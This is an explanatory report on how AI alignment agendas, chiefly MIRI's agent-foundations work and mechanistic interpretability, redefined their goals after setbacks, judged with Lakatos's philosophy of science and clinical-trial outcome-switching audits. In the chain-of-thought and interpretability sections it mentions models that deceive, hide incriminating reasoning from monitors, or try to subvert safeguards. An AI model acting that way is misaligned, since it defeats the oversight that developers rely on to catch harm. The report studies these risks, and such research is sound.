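# How AI alignment research agendas changed their goals after setbacks

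## What an agenda's goal is, and how to judge a change of goal

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Its main concern is misaligned AI, a system that pursues some other aim and could cause a catastrophe in doing so if it were capable enough. The field has no accepted theory of how to prevent this, and researchers work within many separate agendas. An agenda is a research programme with a stated goal, a method, and an account of how reaching the goal would make AI safer.

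Since 2014, researchers on several prominent agendas have set an ambitious goal, found it out of reach, and then described success differently. In one of the two leading cases, interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, moved from seeking a complete understanding of a network towards auditing and debugging. In the other, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, moved from eliciting what an AI system knows to explaining its behaviour from its structure.

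Changing an agenda's goal after a setback can be the best decision a research group makes, or a way to avoid admitting that something failed. The two look much alike from outside because in both cases the group publishes a new plan, often under a new name, and continues working. To tell them apart, we need to look carefully at exactly what changed and draw on fields that have studied the problem for longer.

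### The layers of a goal

An agenda's end goal is its ultimate purpose, such as avoiding a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Below that is the stated goal, which is the result the researchers publicly said they would pursue in order to reach the end goal. Next comes the method, and last the measure of progress, which the researchers use to judge whether the work is going well.

For example, many current language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and one agenda proposes to supervise this text. The rationale, according to the 2025 edition of Arb Research's annual review of technical AI safety, is that a human or AI supervisor who reads the chain of thought can notice deception or scheming before it leads to a harmful output. The end goal is to avoid harm from a misaligned model. The stated goal is to detect misalignment from the written reasoning.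 The method is to build monitors that read it, and a natural measure of progress would be the share of deliberately planted misbehaviour that the monitors catch.

One layer of an agenda can change without the others. If the monitors catch everything in the test set, the researchers will want a harder test set, but the rest of the agenda can stay the same. If human readers are too slow, a second AI model can do the reading, which changes the method but not the stated goal.

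A change to the stated goal is more serious. As Arb Research noted, the approach depends on the chain of thought remaining faithful, meaning that the text reflects how the model reached its answer. If models learned during training to keep incriminating thoughts out of the text, the researchers could decide to aim only at models that had not learned this. They would still be working against misaligned AI with the same monitors and tests, but their new goal would exclude the models that hide their reasoning, which are presumably the most dangerous. The old argument from the stated goal to the end goal would no longer hold, and the researchers should give readers a new one.

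A stated goal also includes how bad a situation the method has to cope with. Arb Research gives each agenda a "target case". It labels chain-of-thought monitoring "average" and AI control "worst-case", since AI control looks for ways to get useful work from models on the assumption that they are actively trying to subvert their safeguards. The labels are rough, because the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, but the distinction is real. In the strict sense, a worst-case solution has to work for every AI system that training could produce, including one that deceives. An agenda can move from the worst case to the average case while its one-line summary stays the same, so a reader who compares only the summaries will miss the change.

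### Why the question is hard in alignment

Alignment researchers can rarely test whether they have achieved their goal. Arb Research defines the field as technical work to stop "future cognitive systems" from doing large unintended harm, and nobody can run an experiment on a future system. Researchers therefore use proxy tasks, which are tasks measurable on today's models that stand in for a goal they cannot yet test directly.

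An agenda therefore seldom fails in a way that everyone can see. Progress on the proxy task may slow down, somebody may find an argument that the full goal is impossible, or the researchers may lose confidence. Each of these calls for judgement, and a group can have good reasons to change course without a decisive result. The proxy can also replace the stated goal without anyone deciding that it should. Researchers who spend three years improving a score on small models may come to treat the score as the purpose of their work.

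The field has also kept no shared record of what became of its goals. The 2023 shallow review, a long index of live alignment agendas, opened with the complaint that there was no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why, what is renamed". Gavin, one of its compilers, wrote that the live agendas had "changed completely" in the five years since he had entered the field. The names had changed too. When he arrived, people still called the subject "AGI safety" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), and by 2023 he and his colleagues had half given up on the term "AI safety" because others had stretched its meaning.

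Even the compilers could not always find out what had happened to a group. Ought wanted developers to supervise the process by which an AI system reaches its answers, rather than the outcomes. The compilers could report only that Ought had gone through a pivot or spin-off "of some sort" and that most of its former staff had moved to a new organisation.

The 2025 edition from Arb Research also covers work that did not succeed, which addresses part of the complaint. But a survey that reviewers assemble afterwards is a much weaker tool than a register in which researchers record their goals before they start.

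### Progressive and degenerating programmes

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos took up the related question of when scientists may reasonably keep a theory that has made false predictions. Karl Popper had argued that a theory is scientific only if some observation could refute it, and he expected scientists to abandon refuted theories. In the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), Lakatos replied that real scientists "have thick skins". They call the conflicting fact an anomaly, look for a hypothesis that would rescue the theory, and work on something else if they don't find one.

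He did not think this irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) sets out his account, in which we should judge a whole research programme, a series of theories that share a hard core of central claims. A protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses surrounds the core, and scientists usually need both to predict anything. For example, an astronomer can't predict where a planet will be tonight from Newton's laws of motion and gravitation alone, but also has to make assumptions about how many bodies there are, how heavy they are and how they are moving.

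The core and the auxiliary hypotheses together imply a prediction. If the prediction fails, at least one of these premises is false, but the astronomer cannot tell which by logic alone. Scientists in a programme protect the core and revise the auxiliary hypotheses.

That could excuse anything, so Lakatos added two conditions. A revision is theoretically progressive if the new theory predicts facts that its predecessor did not, and that no one would have expected from a rival theory or common opinion. It is empirically progressive if some of those predictions come true. A programme that meets both conditions is progressive, and any other is degenerating. In a degenerating programme, Lakatos wrote, theories "are fabricated only in order to accommodate known facts".

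*Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two cases in which astronomers made the same repair to Newton's system, with opposite results. In the first, Uranus was not following the orbit that Newtonian mechanics predicted. Astronomers kept Newton's theory and questioned the assumption that the solar system had only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be to pull Uranus off course, and their work led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846.

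Mercury's orbit also differed from what Newton's theory predicted. Its perihelion, the point of the orbit nearest the sun, advanced faster than expected. Astronomers again proposed an additional planet, Vulcan, this time between Mercury and the sun, but it did not exist. The anomaly remained unexplained until Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for it without a new planet.

The two repairs were equally good science when they were proposed. Each kept the core, changed one auxiliary assumption and gave observers something to look for. We therefore cannot tell whether a revision is learning or evasion from its form, or from the fact that it rescues the programme. Both repairs had the merit that a search of the sky could show them to be wrong. If an astronomer had responded to the failed searches by claiming that Vulcan was too dark to see, or that Newtonian mechanics had only ever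 been a theory of the outer planets, the conflict with observation would have disappeared but nobody would have learned anything. Astronomers instead kept Newton's theory and left Mercury's orbit unexplained for decades, and Lakatos thought they were right to do so.

An alignment agenda differs from Newtonian astronomy because its goal is something to achieve, and it may make few predictions about the world. An idea that Lakatos published in 1968 fits alignment agendas better. He was criticizing the work of Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who tried to build a logic that would measure how far evidence supports a scientific theory. Carnap's problem led to sub-problems, which led to more sub-problems, and he and his followers solved many of them. The programme looked busy and successful to its supporters. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos thought it had drifted from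 the confirmation of scientific theories to technical papers about drawing coloured balls out of an urn.

He called this a degenerating problem-shift, in which researchers end up solving problems less interesting than the one they began with, and in extreme cases only problems they created along the way. He thought a programme that ended up solving a different problem had done well if the new problem mattered more than the old one. His verdict on Carnap went against the common opinion of the time, which was that Carnap had won his debate with Popper. But even if he was wrong about Carnap, a steady flow of solved problems does not show that a programme is getting nearer to its goal.

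### Outcome switching in clinical trials

Medicine has a narrower version of the problem, and researchers there have counted how often it occurs. Before a clinical trial begins, the trialists are supposed to list its outcomes, the things they will measure to decide whether the treatment works, in a public registry. The primary outcome is the main basis for that decision, and secondary outcomes add to it. Outcome switching occurs when, without telling the reader, the trialists leave registered outcomes out of the published article, swap primary and secondary outcomes, or add new ones.

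Presenting whichever outcome worked as the purpose of a trial is misleading because an outcome can look significant by chance. If a drug does nothing and researchers test it on fourteen independent outcomes, each with the customary 5 per cent risk of a false positive, the probability that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 per cent. Readers can allow for this if they see all fourteen results, but not if they see only the one that worked. Real outcomes tend to be correlated, which usually lowers the probability but doesn't remove the problem.

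Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, measured how common the practice is in leading journals. They examined all 67 trials published in five such journals between 19 October and 30 November 2015. They compared each article with the protocol written before the trial began or, if none was public, with the registry entry. One researcher extracted the outcomes, a second checked them, and a senior clinician repeated the extraction. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a guideline that asks authors to report every pre-specified outcome and explain any change.

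The trialists correctly reported 76 per cent of the 97 primary outcomes they had named. Only 55 per cent of the 818 secondary outcomes appeared in the articles. The trialists also reported 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of more than five per trial. Fifty-eight of the 67 trials (87 per cent) had discrepancies that called for a correction. The team wrote to the journals about each of the 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters, none of them in the *New England Journal of Medicine* or the *Journal of the American Medical Association*.

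For judging a change of goal, one coding rule matters more than these totals. Goldacre and colleagues counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the trialists disclosed the change in the article, because there are often valid reasons for a change. Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected to the audit, saying that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship" and that an outcome that looked sensible at the start can turn out to be wrong. That is true, and CONSORT lets trialists change an outcome if they declare and explain the change. The auditors themselves added two outcomes at the end of their study that were not in their protocol, and listed them as additions.

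An announced change is acceptable because the reader knows what the researchers first set out to measure and what they measured in the end, and can accept the explanation or discount the result. If researchers change the goal without saying so, the reader can't see the original goal, and the result looks like success at what they promised. In the audited trials, researchers marked only about 14 per cent of their new outcomes as new.

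Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* suggested that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. This took trained auditors one to seven hours per trial. It takes much longer in alignment, because there is no registry entry to start from.

The audit does not show that anyone meant to deceive. Goldacre and colleagues deliberately did not comment on motives, and they did not judge whether the switches would harm patients. They do cite a 2015 systematic review that gives some grounds for suspicion. In the eight studies that checked whether switching favoured statistically significant outcomes, it did so in half of the trials.

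Psychologists have a name for a similar practice. In 1998 Norbert Kerr coined the term HARKing, for hypothesising after the results are known. Researchers who do this form a hypothesis after seeing their data, then present it as if they had held it from the start. The hypothesis may well be true, but the data cannot test it, because the researchers built it to fit those data.

Lakatos and Elie Zahar reached a similar rule by studying astronomy, in a paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. The advance of Mercury's perihelion was already known before Einstein, yet it counted in favour of general relativity because he had not devised the theory to explain it. An alignment group does something like HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known) when it aims at a complete solution, obtains a partial one, and then writes as though the partial one had been the plan.

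### Five tests for a change of goal

These sources suggest five questions to ask whenever an agenda changes its stated goal. The list was compiled for the alignment cases in this report and is not an established standard in the field. Neither Lakatos nor the medical auditors proposed it.

1. *Did the researchers announce the change?* A reader should be able to find a place where they name the old goal, name the new one and admit that one has replaced the other. A new paper with a new aim is not enough.
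2. *What was the reason?* CONSORT asks for reasons as well as a declaration. A failed experiment or an impossibility argument is evidence about the old goal. A shortage of money, or a belief that powerful AI will arrive sooner than expected, may justify doing something else, but it leaves open whether the old goal was within reach.
3. *Does the new goal serve the same end?* This is the lesson of the quarrel with Carnap. The new goal may be smaller than the old one, provided that somebody can explain how reaching it would still help to avoid the catastrophe.
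4. *Can the new goal fail?* The predictions of Neptune and Vulcan could. A goal such as "improving our understanding of AI systems" hardly can, because almost any result will satisfy it.
5. *Did the researchers withdraw the claims that rested on the old goal?* If a group once promised that its method would let developers verify that a model is safe, and has since dropped the goal that would have made this possible, the promise should go too. Lakatos regarded it as a matter of intellectual honesty "to keep the record public".

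Readers can check the record to see whether a group announced a change of goal or withdrew a claim. It is harder to judge whether the new goal serves the same end, because that depends on arguments about AI systems that do not yet exist, and competent people can disagree about it for years. An unannounced change is also weaker evidence of trouble in alignment research than in medicine. Researchers running clinical trials have a legal duty to register the outcomes they plan to measure, whereas an alignment group may have stated its goal only once, in a blog post, and never thought of it as binding.

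A change can be made openly and still be mistaken. The astronomers who looked for Vulcan had a good reason, kept to the same end and made a claim that observation could refute, but the planet did not exist. A judgment that a programme is degenerating can also be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an embarrassing case from 1974, when Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, judged that the programme explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating. Thirteen years later, James Flynn showed large differences in scores between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead.

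An agenda can also fail by refusing to change its goal. The tests can't detect this failure because they apply only when a goal changes. A group can keep its original goal for ten years, solving one sub-problem after another, and never have to answer any of the five questions. Lakatos was lenient with such groups. He thought that a young programme might need decades to start making progress, and that adherents could stick with a degenerating one as long as they admitted its failures.

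Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, saw a dilemma in this. A criterion that obliges scientists to abandon degenerating programmes will end some that would have recovered, but one that only describes programmes and lets everyone carry on is hard to distinguish from having no rule. Lakatos answered that a philosopher's task was to appraise programmes, not to advise scientists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his surviving letters to Feyerabend include threats to write a reply but no developed one. The five tests are open to the same objection. They can help readers judge how a group handled a change of goal, but whether it should have changed sooner, or at all, depends on what the group knew about its problem at the time.

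## 2014 to 2024: MIRI seeks a theory of safe agents and declares that it failed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, is one of the oldest groups working on alignment. Bourgon (2024) writes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the group turned to the alignment problem. From 2013 it concentrated on developing a mathematical theory of how a reliable agent would reason, which its researchers hoped to have before anyone built a powerful AI system.

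### The 2014 agenda

MIRI published its technical agenda and six supporting papers at the end of 2014. It later renamed the agenda to distinguish it from a second one, and explained the new name in a note added to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argued that good behaviour in tests would not be enough to show that a system was safe. The paper cited an experiment in which a genetic algorithm had to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The algorithm instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A system more intelligent than its programmers could find much stranger shortcuts, and one of them might be catastrophic.

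MIRI's researchers therefore wanted a formal understanding of why a system should behave well. This required a precise statement of the problem the system is meant to solve and an account of why the actual system can be expected to solve it. The account had to wait until somebody had a design for such a system, but researchers could start on the problem statement at once.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal solution, in which a player lays out every possible sequence of moves as a tree and works backwards from the ends. No computer can build the full tree, but a programmer who understands it knows what a practical chess program is approximating.

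MIRI's researchers expected the theory to make aligned systems easier to design, doubted that all the problems could be fully solved, and accepted that the work might turn out to be irrelevant. But they held that some of the theory had to be developed before the systems were built, and MIRI has never given up that view.

### How can an agent trust its successor?

One problem on the agenda concerns an agent that can build a more intelligent agent, or rewrite itself into one. The agent should first make sure that its successor is safe. It can't work out everything the successor would do, because an agent that could do so would already be as smart as the successor. It therefore needs a general argument for trusting the successor, and the obvious one is that the successor reasons the same way the agent does and that this way of reasoning is sound.

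Soares and Fallenstein discussed this argument for agents that rely on formal proof. Suppose both agents use the same formal system T, which is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The successor will take an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action is safe. To conclude that all these actions really will be safe, the first agent needs to prove the following for every relevant statement φ:

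*If T proves φ, then φ is true.*

T cannot prove this for every φ unless T is inconsistent. Let φ be the statement that 0 = 1. T can prove that 0 does not equal 1. If it could also prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it could conclude that T never proves 0 = 1, and so that T is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out for any consistent system of this strength. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including that every action is safe.

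Löb's theorem generalizes this result. A theory T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only when T can already prove φ. The first agent can therefore rely on its successor's proof that an action is safe only if it can prove the same thing itself. Because of this problem, called the Löbian obstacle, the first agent must check the successor's actions one by one, which it cannot do if the successor is smarter.

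The first agent could use a stronger system that proves T sound, and leave T to its successor. But the successor would then have to give *its* successor a system weaker than T, so each generation would lose some reasoning power. The tiling problem is MIRI's name for the broader question of when an agent will preserve its desirable properties, such as safety, in the agents it creates. By 2014, MIRI researchers had partial solutions in toy models. They had also found many of the same obstacles in early systems that reasoned with probabilities, so giving up strict proof did not easily avoid them.

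### What logical induction achieved

A related problem was how to be uncertain about mathematics. Soares and Fallenstein imagined a box containing a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. An observer may know exactly how the machine works and still not know where the ball will land, because the calculation is too long. Standard probability theory does not allow for this kind of uncertainty, since it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes.

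In 2016 MIRI researchers published a solution they called logical induction. Their algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them over time. It treats each probability as the price of a bet that pays out if the statement is true, and sets the prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

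The algorithm is far too slow for practical use. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, said that machine learning researchers were not using it and were not supposed to. He was excited that someone could now write down a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody could do a few years earlier. He called it an interesting hint but not a full answer.

Logical induction was real progress by the agenda's own standard. Like Shannon's tree, it is an ideal solution that nobody can run, but it addresses only one of the agenda's problems. On corrigibility, or designing an agent that accepts correction, the only MIRI achievement Soares could list was an early statement of the problem.

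### New directions in private

In 2017 MIRI began a second line of research while continuing the first. Soares wrote the following year that the researchers on the new project were writing software to test their ideas. One aim was to develop an alternative to gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments. The alternative would be an entirely new foundation for optimisation, designed from the start to be transparent and possible to align. Soares wrote that nobody on the project expected it to end soon, and that some hoped it would open a way to tackle all the basic alignment problems.

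He also described the general goal of MIRI's research as "deconfusion", which meant becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense, as mathematicians learned to do with infinity. This is close to the conceptual tools MIRI sought in 2014, but it is harder to tell when research has failed to achieve it. Soares conceded that the evidence for progress was mostly abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations.

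In MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Scott Garrabrant took over from Soares the job of predicting each year how much progress the group would make in each research area. Outsiders could check such predictions against MIRI's published results. This became much harder later in 2018, when MIRI decided to keep most new results internal unless it had a specific reason to release them.

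Soares gave several reasons for the policy. A successful theory of optimisation might help other people build more powerful AI, much as probability theory helped produce modern machine learning. Researchers who worried about this were avoiding whole areas of thought, and they reported thinking more freely in closed sessions. Explaining half-finished ideas also took time. He acknowledged that MIRI would receive less scientific feedback and that donors would find it harder to judge the work, but he expected research to go faster overall.

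The tiling problem shows how little evidence outsiders had for judging MIRI's progress. Soares wrote in 2018 that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the problem, and that a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually." In its fundraiser that year, MIRI called its recent public results relatively small compared with this forthcoming paper, so it was asking donors to give weight to a result they could not yet read.

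### The failure of 2020

In December 2019 MIRI still reported "steady progress" on the new directions, though it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others looked for something new. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) described the outcome more mildly, as less concrete progress than the group had expected.

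This verdict applied to the project MIRI began in 2017. MIRI continued to support the older theoretical work, by then known as Agent Foundations. In the same update, it recommended two new public results, including infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy's framework for agents whose hypotheses may all be false.

Soares said he did not know whether the project had failed because MIRI had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong. Another group might try again if MIRI had made mistakes, but nobody should if the theory was wrong. Outsiders might have helped settle the question if they could have read the work, but most of it was still private, and MIRI warned that its public work was not representative.

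He also gave a reason that had little to do with the theory's merits. He argued that alignment researchers were working to a deadline, and that if a project was moving too slowly, they were better off switching to one that could succeed in time.

### From research to policy

MIRI's new chief executive, Bourgon, published an update in January 2024. By then the group had extended this argument to the whole field, and thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. But the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected, especially after ChatGPT's release. MIRI's main objective was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better. Bourgon thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan he knew of looked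 worse to him. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called communication and policy the group's new top priority.

The Agent Foundations team left at the end of June. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about this work producing significant results "within the relevant timeframes". It praised the team's research and did not say the theory was mistaken.

By the start of 2026, MIRI was mainly a policy and communications organisation. At the end of 2024, its staff had said that it was still doing some alignment research, but much less than before. During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee said that donations had recently funded the work of its technical governance team and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Giving a personal opinion, the employee called the Agent Foundations team a great success and said that a later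 research push, in 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing".

### Judging the change

MIRI announced its failure more plainly than most research groups do, and admitted that it had lost the hopes it held in 2018. This fits Richard Ngo's later remark that the older generation of alignment researchers knew what it was giving up. MIRI's end goal stayed the same, since a halt is meant to prevent the same catastrophe as the theory was. Unlike "deconfusion", the new goal has a clear test of failure, because governments either agree to a halt or they do not.

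Because MIRI's reasons included a shortage of time, it is still unclear whether the project would eventually have worked. The private research might have answered that, but outsiders cannot examine it. In August 2024, Abram Demski, a member of the Agent Foundations team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that secretive research lacks the feedback that public research gets, and that his impression was that this slows it down significantly. Soares had predicted the opposite, and both relied on what they had seen inside MIRI rather than on measurements.

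During the 2025 fundraiser, an outsider asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over several years. A MIRI employee replied that it published no complete list because it wanted the freedom to try unusual projects without justifying each one at length, not because it feared speeding up AI. The employee added that donors who wanted a more definite product should give MIRI less money. That policy may suit some donors, but it doesn't help people learn from the projects that failed.

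### Did MIRI drop theory too soon?

Some people thought MIRI was wrong to part with its theorists. One reader of the announcement pointed out that a pause in AI development is useful only if somebody uses the extra time, and asked why MIRI would not keep sponsoring research on problems it believed had to be solved. Someone at MIRI had already dissented in a footnote to Bourgon's update, arguing that research was still what the group did best in the medium to long term. This person wanted more of the research to be empirical and to support regulation.

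The objection shows a problem with the argument that too little time remains to develop the theory. The theory will probably come too late if governments do not halt AI development. But MIRI is working for a halt, and if it succeeds, researchers may have decades to develop the theory, which would make MIRI's old research more valuable.

A MIRI employee answered that the group still sponsored some alignment research and was open to sponsoring more, including work that would be useful only after a pause. Its leaders did not have enough hope in Agent Foundations to keep funding it, though the employee was glad that it existed. According to Bourgon's update, Soares and Yudkowsky also thought people should use the extra time to enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. The reader who raised the objection had anticipated this and argued that those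 people would presumably want as much earlier work as possible.

The work has continued outside MIRI. Demski still regards tiling as his main research programme, and the funding proposal *Understanding Trust* describes a lecture series on the problem for 2025. ALTER (2024), an Israeli non-profit, reported that research on infra-Bayesianism was also continuing. But MIRI's decision left the theorists without an institution or salaries, and Demski had to set up a page where readers could pay for his research directly.

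## 2019 to 2024: interpretability aims at full understanding

Unlike MIRI's theorists, interpretability researchers study existing neural networks to find out what they have learned. A network turns an input into an answer through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training sets the multipliers, called weights, automatically, so developers can read every weight and still not know why the network gives a particular answer.

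Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour from its weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. Chris Olah, who led OpenAI's Clarity team and later worked at Anthropic, hoped that people could understand a whole network this way.

### Four uses for looking inside

The first record of how Olah thought this would make AI safer is Evan Hubinger's post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), which gives Hubinger's understanding of those views after long exchanges with Olah. Olah commented that the post was "a pretty accurate description of my present views".

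Hubinger listed four uses for interpretability in Olah's order of importance. The first was auditing, in which developers would examine a model before releasing it and, if it had learned something dangerous, discard it and try again. The second was deliberate design, in which engineers would build models using an understanding of how they work instead of trial and error. Third, trainers could give a model feedback on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer itself, though this might teach it to look good only when inspected with interpretability tools. Fourth, people could use a network as a microscope. They would train it to predict data, never let it act, and learn about the world by examining what it had learned. Olah thought such microscopes were unlikely to compete with AI systems that act, so he placed most of his hope in the other uses.

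The Clarity team used a game to measure its progress on auditing. One researcher tampered with an image classifier, for example by making it label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another had to work out what had changed, using only interpretability tools and without looking at the classifier's mistakes. The team wanted tools that would catch such problems reliably.

Auditing was therefore part of the agenda from the beginning, but researchers who turned to it in 2025 had changed their view of how much of a network an auditor had to understand. In 2019 Olah compared understanding a network to turning a compiled program back into code that people can read. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, but it would accurately describe the network.

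One reader asked what "faithful" meant. Gabriel Goh of the Clarity team said he could not claim to speak for Olah, but offered a working definition that the readable version should be able to replace the original network without affecting its final accuracy. He added that the team was not interested in "interpretable approximations" of the network.

Hubinger's 2019 account said auditing would help only as long as the AI was not actively trying to deceive the tools, so the most important use of interpretability at the time was not a worst-case solution. Four years later, Olah described a goal without this exception.

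### A complete list of features

Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, described an ambitious direction that served as a "north star" for his team's research. He wrote that, for safety, researchers would like to be able to say that a model will never lie, or never manipulate people. Machine learning researchers normally measure average performance on a given kind of data, which does not support such claims because "never" covers every possible input, including inputs unlike any the developers have tried.

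Researchers can't check how a network behaves on every input. But if they had a complete set of its features, meaning all the properties it can represent, they might be able to check those instead. This idea became known as enumerative safety.

Olah called the goal vague and highly speculative, and said it had a significant chance of not working. Given that warning, researchers did not break a promise when they later moved away from it. But it would be hard to show that the goal had failed, because Olah's essay set no date and did not specify how complete the set of features would have to be.

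Olah also explained why his team worked upwards from the smallest parts of a network instead of starting with the questions people cared about. Researchers who want to know where a vision network detects dog heads might train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's activations and predicts whether the picture contains a dog head. The probe may do very well on a layer that has no dog-head detector, because it can make the prediction from that layer's detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. The researchers would then have good evidence for the false conclusion that the layer detects dog heads. Olah said that this kind of mistake was easy to make, and that he and his colleagues had learned this from hard experience.

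### Features and circuits

*Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) had set out three claims for this bottom-up work: neural networks contain meaningful features, interpretable circuits connect these features, and similar features and circuits appear in different networks. A circuit is a group of features and the weights that link them. For example, the Clarity team found that vision networks detect left-facing and right-facing dogs separately, then combine the results to detect dogs facing either way.

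Mathematical reasoning can settle what a small enough circuit does. Olah hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a whole model down into statements about circuits. How much work this would take depended partly on the claim that different networks share features. If that claim was mostly false, researchers would have to start again with each important model instead of building on their work on earlier ones.

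Hubinger's post on *Zoom In* praised its claims as specific, concrete and testable, but the method was slow. Daniel Filan, who reviewed the 2019 post after *Zoom In* came out, noted that the team had inspected weights and neurons by hand, which he did not expect to scale to larger systems. He also wanted to know how well the auditors had done in their game since 2019.

Olah acknowledged in the same discussion that the work might stall. But he said that in 2013 nobody expected this much progress on vision models, and many people thought understanding them was impossible.

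### Superposition

Olah's team came to see superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, as the most worrying obstacle. Each feature is a direction, a pattern of activity across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many features, so researchers can't understand the network by studying its neurons one at a time.

A network with two neurons can store three features this way. For example, a dog in the picture might produce the activations (1, 0), a car (−0.5, 0.87) and snow (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows, these activations point in directions 120 degrees apart. Multiplying the activations by a feature's direction, number by number, and adding the results gives the strength of that feature, with negative totals counted as zero. For a picture with only a dog, the totals are 1 for dog and −0.5 for car and snow, so the calculation correctly finds only the dog.

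The calculation gives wrong values when two features occur together. If a picture contains a dog and a car, their patterns add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the calculation gives 0.5 for each, half the true value. This error matters little if dogs and cars seldom appear in the same picture, so superposition works best when each feature is rare. A network with thousands of neurons also has room for far more directions that hardly interfere with each other.

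Someone who looked only at the first neuron would see its activation rise for dogs and fall for cars and snow, and would struggle to say what it was for. According to Olah, superposition was extensive in language models, which made it much harder to find the kind of structure his team had found in vision models.

### The sparse autoencoder

The proposed remedy was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to take the first one's activations apart. They run a language model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one place in the model. For each recorded list of activations *x*, the autoencoder computes a longer list of feature strengths *f*₁, *f*₂, … *f*ₘ, none of them negative. It then multiplies each strength by a learned direction and adds the results to get *x̂*, its reconstruction of *x*. Training makes the following quantity, called the loss, as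 small as possible:

*L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)*

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, summed over all neurons. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. Researchers choose λ to set how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy. They also keep each learned direction at length 1, because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

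Without the sparsity penalty, an autoencoder with many features could reconstruct the activations in many ways, most of them uninterpretable. Researchers hoped that, if the language model used only a few features at a time, the sparsest good reconstruction would recover those features. After training, they looked at the texts on which each feature was most active and tried to name it.

The earlier picture of a dog and a car has activations (0.5, 0.87). The table lists several ways the autoencoder could describe it, with λ set to 0.1. The last uses a fourth feature, whose direction is also (0.5, 0.87).

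| Active features | Squared error | Sparsity penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Dog at 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Dog at 1, car at 1 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "Dog and car together" at 1 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The third description matches what the network stored and beats the first two, but the fourth is equally accurate and has half the third's loss. If dogs and cars appear together often enough in the training data, and the autoencoder has a spare feature, training will favour a separate feature for the combination.

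### Better scores and better understanding

Researchers scored sparse autoencoders on reconstruction and sparsity, the two quantities in the loss. They measured reconstruction by how closely *x̂* matched *x*, or by how much worse the language model predicted text when *x̂* replaced *x*. They measured sparsity by the average number of features active at once. A new design counted as an improvement if it reconstructed the activations better at the same level of sparsity.

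Researchers can calculate both scores automatically for any model, which made them convenient proxies. Neither measures whether a person can understand the features. In the example, the combined feature improves sparsity without worsening reconstruction, but the "dog" feature doesn't activate when the dog is with a car. An auditor who relied on the "dog" feature to find every picture with a dog would miss the ones that also show a car. This would matter more if a feature for deception failed to activate in some of the situations where a model deceives.

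The autoencoder also fails to reconstruct part of the model's activations, and the average error does not show whether that part is noise or something rare and important. Rare cases matter most when the claim is that a model will never lie.

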